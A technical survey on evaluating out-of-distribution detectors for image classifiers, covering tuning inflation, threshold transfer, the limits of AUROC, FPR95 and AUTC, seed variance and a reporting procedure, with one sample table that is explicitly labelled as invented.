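A familiar image should lie close to one class and at very uneven distances from the rest. The simplest tuned alternative has one constant α and uses $\alpha\operatorname{Var}_c d_c(x)-\min_c d_c(x)$. Larger fits combine 13 summary numbers, such as the energy and the gap between the two largest logits, or use the features directly. The features are "whitened", meaning rotated and rescaled so that the training images spread equally around their class means in every direction. A ridge fit gives each input a weight and penalizes large weights. These are the AUROC results:

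| Fit | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | Inflation | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.13% | 89.13% | 0.00 | 80.84% | 80.84% | 0.00 |
| One constant, tuned on the test dataset's other half | 89.91% | 89.39% | 0.52 | 82.28% | 80.75% | 1.53 |
| 13 summaries, ridge | 92.09% | 90.15% | 1.94 | 85.23% | 80.42% | 4.80 |
| 13 summaries, neural network | 93.37% | 89.84% | 3.53 | 87.62% | 79.77% | 7.85 |
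| Whitened features, ridge | 98.91% | 91.65% | 7.26 | 94.51% | 74.70% | 19.82 |

In within-dataset tests, the ridge fit on the features appears to improve on the untuned score by 9.78 points on ImageNet and 13.67 points on CIFAR-100. On a new dataset, the ImageNet gain falls to 2.52 points, and the CIFAR-100 fit does 6.14 points worse than the untuned score. A team that trusted the within-dataset result on CIFAR-100 would therefore replace the untuned score with a worse one.

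Lee and Kang also tested the common practice of choosing one constant on the validation dataset that OpenOOD designates. This showed essentially no inflation, at −0.02 points on ImageNet and an average of 0.01 on CIFAR-100, though the CIFAR-100 figure ranged from −1.19 to 0.52 across the six architectures. They call this sound practice, and for one constant it seems to be. But tuning helped very little. The tuned constant beat the untuned score by 0.27 points on ImageNet and lost to it by 0.10 on CIFAR-100.

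More varied tuning data would reduce the inflation. When the fit used the distances to all the CIFAR-100 classes, inflation fell from 25.93 points with one other OOD dataset to 16.83 with five, and it was still falling. These benchmarks have too few datasets to show where it would stop falling.

### Recognizing the dataset instead of the unfamiliar

The number of parameters in a fit explains little of the overfitting. When Lee and Kang fitted networks with up to 540,000 parameters to the same 13 summaries on ImageNet, inflation rose only from 1.94 to 3.55 points, and the held-out AUROC hardly changed. Whether the fit could identify which class an image was near mattered more.

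Suppose a CIFAR-10 network places foxes moderately close to the cat class and tractors moderately close to the truck class. In this invented example, the distances to cat, truck and ship are (4, 9, 9) for foxes and (9, 4, 9) for tractors. A detector tuned on foxes can learn to lower the scores of images near the cat class. This works on held-out images of foxes but doesn't help detect tractors. If the distances are sorted first, foxes and tractors both give (4, 9, 9), so a rule learned from foxes also applies to tractors.

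Lee and Kang made this comparison with real distances. Both versions of the fit used the same numbers, and only the sorting differed:

| Class distances | ImageNet, held out | Inflation | CIFAR-100, held out | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 88.94% | 3.11 | 80.02% | 6.83 |
| Unsorted | 90.11% | 8.33 | 76.12% | 16.83 |

Unsorted distances inflated the reported result more than sorted ones on all 17 networks, but on ImageNet they also had the higher AUROC on held-out datasets. Class identity reliably makes the reported result too optimistic, but it can also carry information useful on new datasets.

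For linear fits there is a formula for the gap. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the mean features of OOD dataset t and those of the ID images, measured relative to the spread of the features. A fit tuned on t points along $\Delta_t$, while a fit tuned on the other datasets points along their average difference. If $\theta_t$ is the angle between the two directions, then

$$d'_{\text{within}}-d'_{\text{held out}}=\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

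where d′ is the gap between the mean ID and OOD scores in standard deviations. If all OOD datasets differed from the ID images in the same direction, the angle would be zero and tuning would carry over perfectly. With the 13 summaries, the average length is 1.61 and the average cosine 0.891, which gives a gap of about 0.18. With 13 random combinations of the features, the length is only 0.55, but the cosine is 0.403 and the gap about 0.33. The measured gaps were 0.17 and 0.41.

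The predicted and measured gaps had a rank correlation of 0.973 across 274 pairs of fit and network. Lee and Kang present the formula as a way to identify unreliable fits without running the hold-out protocol. But computing the angle requires images from several OOD datasets, and a team that has those can run the protocol with little extra work.

### Detectors with nothing to tune

A score with no settings needs no tuning data and is easier to move to a new network. Lee and Kang found that the best α was 0.0761 on one ResNet-50 and 0.0073 on another that differed only in its training recipe, because the variance of the class distances was 24 times the nearest distance on the first network and 1,651 times on the second. A team that switches checkpoints may therefore have to retune the detector as well as reset the threshold. Dividing α by the network's ratio of nearest distance to variance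 removes much of the problem. A published constant rescaled this way came within 0.05 points of the untuned score on average across the 11 ImageNet networks.

The untuned score had the highest average AUROC of the 11 detectors compared on both benchmarks, even though four competitors had settings chosen on the test sets. It was weaker on near-OOD data, which contains unfamiliar objects that resemble the training classes. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 76.54%, compared with 78.06% for plain softmax.

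The cosine detector of Techapanurak and colleagues replaces the network's final layer, so it requires retraining. The new layer compares the direction of the features with a learned direction for each class, and the largest cosine is the detection score. The network predicts the scale that turns cosines into logits, which is useful because the best fixed scale differs between datasets. In their tests, a fixed scale of 64 gave an AUROC of 95.66% with CIFAR-100 but 87.06% with CIFAR-10, where 32 gave 96.53%. The new layer lowered the WideResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.04% to 78.53%, so they suggest keeping an ordinary network for classification if that loss matters.

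OOD data can influence a detector's design even when the detector has no settings to tune. Techapanurak and colleagues removed weight decay from the final layer, which raised AUROC with CIFAR-100 from 91.30% to 95.84% on shrunken Tiny ImageNet, one of their test sets. Making a design choice this way can fit the detector to the benchmark, just as tuning a constant can, and a hold-out protocol that starts from the finished detector will not reveal it.

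Avoiding OOD data also doesn't guarantee a better detector. Hsu proposed a detector designed to avoid learning from OOD data. Zhang and colleagues found that its far-OOD AUROC was higher than ODIN's on CIFAR-10 (95.51% against 87.96%) but lower on ImageNet-1K (85.51% against 89.47%). Mondal and colleagues propose keeping the constant but choosing it from ID data alone, by treating some of the classifier's own classes as unfamiliar. When Lee and Kang tried this on CIFAR-100, the chosen constant varied tenfold depending on which classes they left out, and the detector performed worse than with no constant.

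### What tuning changes about the threshold

Changing a detector's settings changes its scores, so the threshold has to be chosen afterwards. For example, an image with one logit of 10 and nine of 0 has a maximum softmax probability of 0.9996 at a temperature of 1, but 0.101 at ODIN's temperature of 1,000. A threshold of 0.9 chosen for the original detector would reject every image at the higher temperature.

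Recomputing the threshold on fresh ID images restores the 95% acceptance rate, so the inflation appears only in the share of OOD inputs accepted. Lee and Kang mainly measure AUROC, but they also give FPR95 for the same fits:

| Fit | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.70% | 41.70% | 72.72% | 72.72% |
| One constant, designated validation set | 41.32% | 40.75% | 73.42% | 73.22% |
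| 13 summaries, neural network | 29.27% | 39.06% | 55.97% | 75.51% |
| Whitened features, ridge | 4.98% | 35.32% | 26.20% | 79.84% |

With the ridge fit on ImageNet, a team would expect to accept one OOD image in 20 but would accept more than one in three. The rate of false alarms would look normal, so the team couldn't detect the problem from the ID data.

The AUROC inflation alone would not have predicted these errors. It is similar for the ridge fit on ImageNet (7.26 points) and the neural network on CIFAR-100 (7.85), yet FPR95 rises by 30 points for the first and 20 for the second. The results also don't show how a frozen threshold would perform, because FPR95 is computed with a new threshold, set from the ID test scores, for each fitted detector.

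The protocol of Shafaei and colleagues comes closer to testing this because it applies both the chosen settings and the threshold to the new dataset. But it reports a single accuracy, which can fall because the scores rank the new images badly or because the threshold is in the wrong place. Techapanurak and colleagues switched to AUROC, which measures only the ranking and does not test the threshold. Reporting AUROC alongside the two error rates at the carried-over threshold would distinguish these two causes.

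## What each metric shows and hides about the threshold

The cosine threshold failed in Khosla and Gangadharaiah's test, but AUROC did not show the failure. FPR95 usually cannot show such a failure either, because evaluators tend to compute a new threshold from the test scores.

### What AUROC averages

AUROC is an average over thresholds, most of which nobody would use. Let FPR(t) be the share of OOD inputs accepted at threshold t. If the score of a random ID input serves as the threshold, then

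$$\text{AUROC}=1-E_{t\sim\text{ID}}\,[\text{FPR}(t)]$$

with ties again counting as half. In the hand-graded example with five images of each kind, the CIFAR-10 scores 12, 10, 9, 7 and 4 as thresholds give false-positive rates of 0%, 0%, 0%, 10% and 60%. Their average is 14%, so AUROC is 86%, as before.

AUROC gives equal weight to every ID acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. Half of that weight falls on thresholds that reject more than half of the ID inputs, and only a tenth falls on thresholds that accept at least 90%. Lowering a detector's false-positive rate by 20 points throughout that last range would therefore raise its AUROC by only two points.

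*STOOD-X methodology* (2025) calls AUROC the standard metric on OpenOOD's online leaderboard and argues that, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, the choice of decision boundary doesn't bias the evaluation. This is a good reason to use AUROC for comparing rankings, but not for choosing a threshold.

FPR95 describes performance at one threshold that a team might use. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark on medical tables, found that detectors with a high AUROC mostly had a low FPR95 too, with some exceptions. On one network, a variant of the Mahalanobis score had a clearly lower FPR95 than a detector that compares predicted probabilities with each class's typical pattern, although their AUROCs were similar.

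AUROC and FPR95 also ignore any input that never gets a score. When a network draws boxes around the objects in a picture, only the boxes get scores. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) shows street-scene networks drawing no box around the unfamiliar objects in some images. If a network boxes 20 of 100 unfamiliar objects and the detector wrongly accepts two of the boxes, FPR95 is 10%, even though the network missed the other 80 objects.

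### Whose scores set the 95% point

The evaluation code of detectors, a Python library, treats ID as the positive class. It pools the ID and OOD test scores, computes the ROC curve, and takes the first threshold that accepts at least 95% of the ID inputs. It therefore rejects at most 5% of the ID test inputs, even if a threshold fixed earlier would have rejected 20%. The code also returns the threshold, so an evaluator could try it on another network or dataset.

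pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* treats OOD as positive, so its 95% point comes from the OOD test scores. This threshold changes with every OOD dataset, and a team could not set it without examples of the inputs to come. For image segmentation, where every pixel gets a score, the library repeats the calculation for each image and averages the results, so each image has its own threshold.

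| Source | Scores that set the 95% point | Same threshold for every OOD dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| detectors | ID test scores | yes |
| Zhu and colleagues, on conventional practice | ID scores, typically from the classifier's whole validation set | yes |
| pytorch-ood | OOD test scores | no |
| Zhang and colleagues, by their definition | OOD test scores | no |

*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, is harder to classify because it treats OOD as positive but defines its 95% point by the ID data.

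The result can change considerably depending on whether the 95% target applies to ID or OOD inputs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) calculate both versions on one set of artificial scores in *beyond AUROC*, the public code for their paper on metrics. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts 35.4% of OOD inputs, while the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs also rejects 23.6% of ID inputs.

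None of the four sources in the table chooses the 95% point on a separate dataset. For another metric, the accuracy of the ID-or-OOD decision, *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* does describe the threshold as typically chosen on a validation set.

Even an ID-based threshold can change from one OOD dataset to the next if the detector changes too. *ODIN*, the public code for Liang and colleagues' detector, lists a separate nudge size for each OOD dataset. For the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the size ranges from 0 for cropped LSUN to 0.0014 for random noise. For each pair of datasets, the program nudges the CIFAR-10 test images by the same amount as the OOD images before calculating the metrics. The CIFAR-10 images therefore get different scores in each test, and the 95% threshold can change as a result. A row of these results covers several detectors, but a deployed system could use only one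 of them.

DeVries and Taylor's detection error uses an even more favourable threshold. It is the lowest error over all thresholds, and finding it requires knowing which test inputs are OOD. The detectors library also takes the minimum, but weights the two error rates by the shares of ID and OOD inputs in the test data. If three quarters of those inputs are OOD, a useless detector that gives every input the same score has an error of 25% in the library and 50% under DeVries and Taylor's definition.

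### One threshold for every OOD dataset

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to evaluations that avoid choosing a threshold. Nobody can predict whether a deployed detector's next unfamiliar input will resemble SVHN or CIFAR-100, so the detector needs one threshold for both. If an evaluator fits a separate threshold to each OOD test set, the reported error rates may not be achievable with any single threshold.

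Their paper compares ODIN with SNGP, a classifier trained to keep its features sensitive to distances between inputs. Three thresholds for ODIN gave these results on SVHN, converted to the terms used here:

| Threshold | ID inputs rejected | SVHN inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the SVHN test set, with equal error rates | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Global, rejecting 5% of ID inputs | 5% | 50.9% |
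| Global, tuned on CIFAR-100 as OOD data | 19.6% | 17.0% |

AUROC is the same in all three rows because the scores are the same. The detector misses half of the SVHN images at the usual 5% rejection rate, but someone who saw only the fitted result might expect it to miss fewer than one in five.

The threshold tuned on CIFAR-100 transferred well to SVHN. Its two error rates average 18.3%, slightly less than the 18.5% of the threshold fitted to SVHN. This is possible because making the two error rates equal does not necessarily minimize their average. However, the CIFAR-100 threshold rejects almost one familiar input in five, which many systems could not tolerate. If both kinds of error do equal harm, it beats the 5% threshold only when more than about 30% of inputs are OOD. If accepting an OOD input does ten times as much harm as rejecting a familiar one, it is better when more than about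 4% are. A threshold might transfer less well between other datasets, so this one case does not establish that tuning on CIFAR-100 is safe.

### The area under the threshold curve

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a metric that penalizes scores lying close together, even when they are in the right order. They plot both error rates against the threshold and average the areas under the two curves. For scores u between 0 and 1, and with ID as the positive class, the area under the threshold curve is

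$$\text{AUTC}=\frac12\int_0^1\big[\text{FPR}(t)+\text{FNR}(t)\big]\,dt$$

where FNR(t) is the share of ID inputs rejected at threshold t. Under the paper's convention the two rates exchange names, but their sum stays the same. Lower is better.

The integral has a simple solution. The area under FPR(t) is the mean OOD score, and the area under FNR(t) is one minus the mean ID score, so

$$\text{AUTC}=\frac12\big[1-(\bar u_{\text{ID}}-\bar u_{\text{OOD}})\big]$$

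AUTC is therefore 0.5 when the two means are equal, and it reaches zero only if every ID input scores 1 and every OOD input scores 0. On the artificial scores of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, the means are 0.243 apart, so AUTC is 0.379. AUROC is 94.3%, so ID inputs usually score higher than OOD inputs, even though much of the score range is unused.

The difference from AUROC lies in how the thresholds are weighted. AUROC gives more weight to thresholds where many ID scores lie, while AUTC spreads the weight evenly over the score range. That makes AUTC depend on the units of the score. Take two detectors, X and Y, with these invented scores:

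| Detector | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | AUTC | AUTC after squaring every score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.889 | 0.267 | 0.250 |
| Y | 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.889 | 0.250 | 0.265 |

Squaring the scores changes which detector has the better AUTC, from Y to X. But squaring keeps these scores in the same order, so it doesn't change either detector's AUROC or FPR95.

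Most detection scores do not lie between 0 and 1, so they need rescaling before AUTC is computed. pytorch-ood maps the lowest of all the pooled test scores to 0 and the highest to 1, so a single extreme score can change the result. For the ten hand-graded scores, AUTC is 0.31. If the highest CIFAR-10 score were 32 instead of 12, AUTC would rise to 0.37, even though that image was already the easiest to accept.

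This rescaling also removes much of the information AUTC could have given about a frozen threshold. It cancels any common multiplier, so checkpoints A and B would have the same AUTC with the maximum logit. If an evaluator rescales separately for each OOD dataset, a rescaled threshold of 0.5 may also correspond to a different original score for each dataset, which defeats the purpose of a common threshold. Fixing the range in advance on separate data would avoid both problems, but AUTC would still depend on the score's units.

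*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* points out that, by design, AUTC does not measure whether the classifier labels ID inputs correctly, so it does not evaluate the whole system. The same paper criticizes FPR95 for relying on one arbitrary threshold. But 95% is an acceptance rate that people can interpret and change to suit their needs, whereas an AUTC of 0.31 does not translate into any number of mistakes. AUTC is best reported alongside AUROC and both 95% figures, as it is in the output of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' own code.

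### Do the metrics choose the same detectors?

The best detector at a single threshold might not be the best over all thresholds. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested this with 20 detectors in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They used a VGG-13 network trained in three ways and a fine-tuned vision transformer, each with four ID datasets. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups, for 48 comparisons in total.

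Their main metric is AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. As the detector accepts more inputs, this curve tracks the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. In the OOD tests, they leave out misclassified ID inputs, so only OOD inputs count as wrong. If π is their share of the test data, then

$$\text{AUGRC}=\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC})+\frac{\pi^2}{2}$$

π is the same for every detector when the network and test set are fixed, so AUGRC and AUROC rank the detectors identically. The study therefore also compares AUROC rankings with FPR95 rankings.

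In each comparison, the authors ranked the detectors across runs and datasets. They then used significance tests to find the top group, which is the best detector and any others they could not distinguish from it or from one another. The table compares the top groups under the two metrics. Overlap is the number of detectors in both groups divided by the number in at least one.

| OOD data | AUGRC winner also in FPR95 top group | Group size, AUGRC | Group size, FPR95 | Overlap |
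|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 75% | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.45 |
| Middle | 88% | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.39 |
| Far | 88% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0.47 |

Overall, the AUGRC winner was in the FPR95 top group in 83% of comparisons, compared with about 21% for a detector picked at random. But the FPR95 groups are larger, averaging 4.1 members against 2.5, which makes it easier for the winner to be in one.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that FPR95 mostly adds winners instead of naming different ones. The results for the middle group fit this conclusion well. If every AUGRC winner there were also an FPR95 winner, the overlap would be about 0.41, based on the average numbers of winners, which is close to the measured 0.39. For near and far OOD data, the same rough calculation gives about 0.7, well above the measured values, so some AUGRC winners must not be FPR95 winners.

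The metric also affects one of the paper's broader findings, that feature-based detectors become more competitive as OOD data get less familiar. Under AUGRC, their share of the top groups rises from 49% for near data to 64% and then 81%. Under FPR95, their share falls from 52% to 42% and then rises to 61%.

Agreement was weakest for networks trained with Deep Gamblers, a method that adds an option to abstain. Ranking detectors by AUROC and FPR95 together produced groups whose overlap with the AUGRC groups was only 0.14 to 0.26 on these networks, compared with 0.41 to 0.75 on the others. The detectors' settings were also tuned for AUGRC, so tuning them for FPR95 might have changed which ones ranked best. AUROC is therefore usually adequate for choosing a shortlist of detectors. The 83% agreement is not evidence that a threshold will work on another network, because FPR95 itself uses a freshly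 fitted threshold.

### Which two numbers to read together

| Question | Numbers to compare |
|---|---|
| Which detector ranks inputs better on this network? | AUROC, and FPR95 with the threshold taken from ID scores |
| Will the threshold already chosen still work? | share of ID inputs rejected and share of OOD inputs accepted, both at the frozen threshold |
| Will resetting the threshold fix a problem with OOD inputs? | share of OOD inputs accepted at the frozen threshold, and FPR95 |

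Judging a frozen threshold requires both error rates, because a detector that rejects everything accepts no OOD inputs but also rejects every ID input. For the last question, suppose the frozen threshold accepts 45% of OOD inputs. If FPR95 is 20%, resetting the threshold on fresh ID inputs should remove most of the 25-point excess, as it did for checkpoint B. If FPR95 is also 45%, the team needs a better network or score, or has to reject more ID inputs.

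## Repeating the evaluation and reporting it

Error rates at a frozen threshold still describe only one network and one choice of unfamiliar classes. To learn how a detector usually performs, a team has to repeat the evaluation. Two published protocols do this, but they vary different things between repetitions.

### Drawing the unfamiliar classes at random

A common test, which Vaze and colleagues also used, takes some classes of a dataset as ID and the rest as OOD. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that published comparisons average at most five such splits, although there are about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ ways to pick 600 ID classes from ImageNet's 1,000. They treat the split as one more random ingredient of the experiment:

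1. Randomly divide the classes into ID and OOD. If a method needs OOD data for training or tuning, give it OOD classes that the test does not use.
2. Randomly divide the images into training, validation and test sets.
3. Train a network on the ID training images, and stop when the validation loss stops falling.
4. Measure AUROC on the test images of the ID classes and the OOD test classes.
5. Repeat with a new seed and average the results.

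This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which approximates an average over all possibilities with an average over random draws. Its standard error is σ/√N for N repetitions.

Kirchheim and colleagues ran 1,000 repetitions per method and dataset, which took about 113 hours on two A100 GPUs. They compared softmax, temperature scaling, ODIN, OpenMax (which adds an "other" class after training) and Monte Carlo dropout (which averages predictions made with random features switched off). They then simulated the usual small experiment 10,000 times, each time drawing five results per method and recording which method had the best average. ODIN usually won most often, but temperature scaling and OpenMax also had a substantial chance of winning. On Tiny ImageNet, under one version of the area under the precision-recall curve, every method won more than 15% of the time, when chance alone would give each of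 the five 20%.

They also counted how many repetitions it took for a Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, to find a significant difference in AUROC. Five or fewer were enough for only six pairings of method and dataset, and even 1,000 were not enough for some pairings. The low counts may be too optimistic. If two equally good methods have a known spread and are compared after each of ten repetitions, at least one test will be "significant" about 19% of the time instead of 5%. However, Welch's test treats the two sets of results as independent. All five methods can run on the same networks, in which case a paired test might have needed fewer repetitions for some comparisons.

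The main experiment changes the classes, the images and the network's seed together, so it can't show how much each contributes. It also doesn't measure the effect of the threshold, or of the architecture and training recipe, which were always the same ResNet-18 setup. The average isn't a safe lower bound for other kinds of OOD data either. Softmax on CIFAR-100 networks tended to do worse on random noise than on held-out CIFAR-100 classes, though it did better on SVHN.

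### Cross-validating with whole classes held out

Ordinary cross-validation divides a dataset into k parts, called folds, and tests on each in turn after training on the others. This fails for detectors trained with outlier exposure, which show the network sample OOD images and teach it to make uncertain predictions on them. If images of one OOD class land in both training and test folds, the class is no longer unfamiliar. The *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* therefore treats the two kinds of data differently:

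1. Divide the ID images into k folds with the same mix of classes in each.
2. Divide the OOD classes into k groups, keeping all images of a class together.
3. Pair each ID fold with one OOD group. Train on the other ID folds, adding the other OOD groups if the method uses outlier exposure, and test on the pair.
4. Average the k results.

If a dataset's classes are grouped into broader categories, and the network learns dog breeds while the OOD classes are all birds, the test is too easy. The protocol therefore takes the same share of OOD classes from every category, then spreads each category's OOD classes over the folds. It also puts every ID subclass in every fold, so that an ID dog breed doesn't look OOD just because it was missing from the training data. According to the paper, each OOD fold will cover every category, but this requires at least k OOD classes per category. CIFAR-100 has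 only five classes per category, so if two of them are OOD, at most two folds can include OOD classes from that category.

The researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and ran eight detectors on 11 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, with and without outlier exposure. They averaged results over 100 random splits as a reference, then ran ten cross-validations and checked whether each found the same significant differences between detectors. In the reference results, 19 of the 28 pairs of detectors differed significantly on the framework's equivalent of FPR95. On average, 9.84 of the ten cross-validations found each of these differences. The averages were 9.24 for AUROC and 8.0 for accuracy at a fixed threshold.

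For the nine pairs with no significant difference in the reference, the cross-validations still found one about two times in ten on average. Most of these apparent errors come from two pairs that narrowly missed significance in the reference, with p-values of 0.059 and 0.074, so the protocol did better than that rate suggests. But the reference has a lenient standard for significance because it isn't corrected for the 28 comparisons. Holm's correction, which requires smaller p-values when there are many tests, would leave only 10 of the 19 differences significant. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use this correction to check their groups of top detectors.

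The agreement is also weaker evidence about training runs than it seems. The paper names the Mann-Whitney test, which treats results as unpaired, but its p-values look like those of a paired signed-rank test over the 22 combinations of datasets and training method. Applying the signed-rank test to the published averages for energy and Mahalanobis gives the same p-value as the paper, 0.0001. The study therefore shows that cross-validation can reproduce an overall ranking across many datasets, which is easier than measuring a small difference on one. The experiments also don't compare cross-validation with the same number of ordinary random splits, so it is unclear how much the carefully chosen folds contribute.

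Five-fold cross-validation, as in the paper's illustration, needs five fine-tuned networks for each setting instead of 100. The spread across those five is a poor substitute for the spread across independent runs, because any two training sets share three quarters of their images. The protocol also always starts from the same pretrained weights, doesn't vary the fine-tuning seed separately, and doesn't include testing a threshold carried over from separate data.

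### How many training runs does a comparison need?

The number depends on how much results vary between runs and on the smallest difference worth finding. Suppose each detector's AUROC has a standard deviation σ of 1.5 points, and a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ of one point at the 5% significance level. If each detector gets its own networks, the number of runs per detector is

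$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{7.85\times 2\times 1.5^2}{1^2}\approx 35.3$$

or about 36, which means training 72 networks. With five runs per detector, the true difference would have to be about three points for the same chance of success. Less stable detectors need far more. Using the standard deviations that Szyc and colleagues found on SVHN, 1.09 points for softmax and 6.29 for Mahalanobis, a one-point difference would take about 320 runs per detector.

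Testing both detectors on the same networks can cut these numbers sharply. If a good network raises both scores, most of its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With a correlation ρ between the two AUROCs, the difference has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_{\text{difference}}=\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

so the formula above is multiplied by 1 − ρ. It is slightly optimistic when runs are few, because the standard deviation also has to be estimated, and the last column allows for this:

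| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the difference | Networks by the formula | Networks for a paired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.12 | 36 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 4 | 6 |

For post-hoc detectors, each network serves both methods, so even the first row halves the training compute. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows the effect of pairing in an economic simulator with 22 shared seeds. The estimated change in a measure of wealth inequality was −0.039. The 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and from −0.097 to 0.018 without it. Sharma also warns that pairing makes the comparison less precise if the paired results are negatively correlated.

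Methods that change training can't share a network, and giving them the same seed number may not help much, because runs with the same seed still diverge when their training images differ (*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, 2026). The correlation therefore has to be measured in a pilot experiment. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, suggests about ten seeds for the pilot, while Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend at least 20, because small samples tend to underestimate the spread. If a pilot gave a spread of 0.9 points when the true value was 1.5, the formula would give 13 independent runs per detector, and the chance of finding the one-point difference would be under 40%.

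With few runs, a test can find a significant difference where none exists. Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five seeds from the same reinforcement-learning algorithm and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). They also advise against using bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results, with fewer than 20 runs. A t-based interval is wider and usually reflects the uncertainty better.

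### When retraining is too expensive

The improvement that needs the least compute is to run every post-hoc detector on each existing network. The next is to search for hyperparameters once and reuse the settings in every run. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found that 100 runs took 1,070 hours when each had its own search, but 21 hours when they all used the settings from one search.

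Those 100 runs give a less precise average than 100 full runs because the luck of a single search affects all of them. If this gives their results a correlation of 0.1, their average is about as precise as that of nine independent runs, and adding more runs could never make it more precise than the average of ten. Randomizing more of the other ingredients, such as the data split and the order of the images, lowers the correlation without extra computation. Changing only the initial weights gave an average at most about as precise as that of two full runs. These experiments measured ordinary task performance, and the results may differ for OOD detection.

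A team can also repeat fine-tuning alone, as in the BERT experiment. A team with only one network can resample the test images, but the resulting interval covers only the choice of images. Using more images doesn't measure variation between training runs, so the conclusion should name that checkpoint and apply only to it. The images may also be related. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting dangerous currents in video, resamples whole videos because results for frames from the same video tend to be similar. It reports the spread over three training seeds separately.

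### The whole procedure

1. Before looking at any test result, write down the model-selection rule, the detectors and their allowed settings, the target ID rejection rate, the main metric, the number of seeds and the reasons for discarding a run.
2. Divide the ID data into training, validation, threshold and test sets. Take the OOD validation data from datasets that the test doesn't use.
3. Train a network and keep the checkpoint that the rule picks.
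4. Compute class means and similar quantities from the training set, and tune the detector only on the validation data.
5. Set the threshold on the separate ID threshold set, for example at the 5th percentile of its scores.
6. Freeze the threshold and apply it to the ID test set and every OOD test set. Record both error rates, then AUROC and FPR95.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with new seeds, running all post-hoc detectors on each network. Use the same rule every time but let it produce a new threshold for each network and detector.
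8. Report every run, the spread of the thresholds, the spread of the error rates and an interval for the paired difference between detectors.

Redrawing the validation, threshold and test sets with each seed helps, where the data allow it. If all the networks share a threshold set that happens to be unrepresentative, the spread across seeds will not show the problem.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) shows that the first step is practical. Its researchers recorded five predictions before their adversarial and OOD experiments, including that their type of score would not beat energy or Mahalanobis on far-OOD data. They also decided which settings to try before examining the test results. Krishnamachari recommends reporting how many runs were discarded and why, and never discarding a run because its main result was poor.

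The table below is a sample report for the maximum logit on six CIFAR-10 networks. **All of its numbers are invented.** The networks have accuracies between 94.9% and 95.3%, and each threshold comes from 1,000 ID images.

| Network | Threshold | ID rejected | CIFAR-100 accepted | SVHN accepted | FPR95, SVHN | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC lead over softmax, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.75 | 5.2% | 47.0% | 19.1% | 19.6% | 96.1% | 1.2 |
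| 2 | 7.48 | 4.4% | 48.2% | 27.6% | 25.6% | 94.8% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 6.47 | 5.9% | 40.6% | 13.9% | 15.7% | 97.0% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 8.08 | 4.7% | 53.0% | 33.5% | 32.5% | 93.1% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 7.34 | 5.5% | 45.2% | 19.7% | 21.0% | 95.8% | 0.9 |
| 6 | 7.09 | 4.9% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 95.5% | 1.3 |
| Mean | 7.20 | 5.1% | 47.3% | 22.8% | 22.8% | 95.4% | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.57 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

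The ID rejection rate is steady because the rule sets a separate threshold for each network. If network 4 had used network 1's threshold of 6.75, it would have rejected only 1.3% of ID images and accepted 55% of SVHN images. Even with its own threshold, network 4 accepts more than twice as many SVHN images as network 3.

The share of SVHN images accepted at the frozen thresholds varies more than FPR95 does, because each threshold has its own sampling error. *RipBench* likewise attributes the larger spread of one of its scores to the choice of operating point, so it sets every model's threshold the same way, on validation data.

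The lead over softmax averages 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.5. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to about −0.5 to 2.5, too wide to tell which detector was better. But these intervals are for an average, and the one network that a team deploys could be far from it. If results follow a normal distribution, a seventh network could accept from about 4% to 42% of SVHN images.

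### Signs of an unstable result

- The lead is smaller than the spread between seeds, and the paper gives no differences measured on the same networks. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), on recognizing facial movements, advises treating gains within the noise as ties.
- The new detector ran on the authors' own network, but the competitors' figures come from earlier papers.
- The paper doesn't state how it chose the checkpoint, or it chose by test AUROC.
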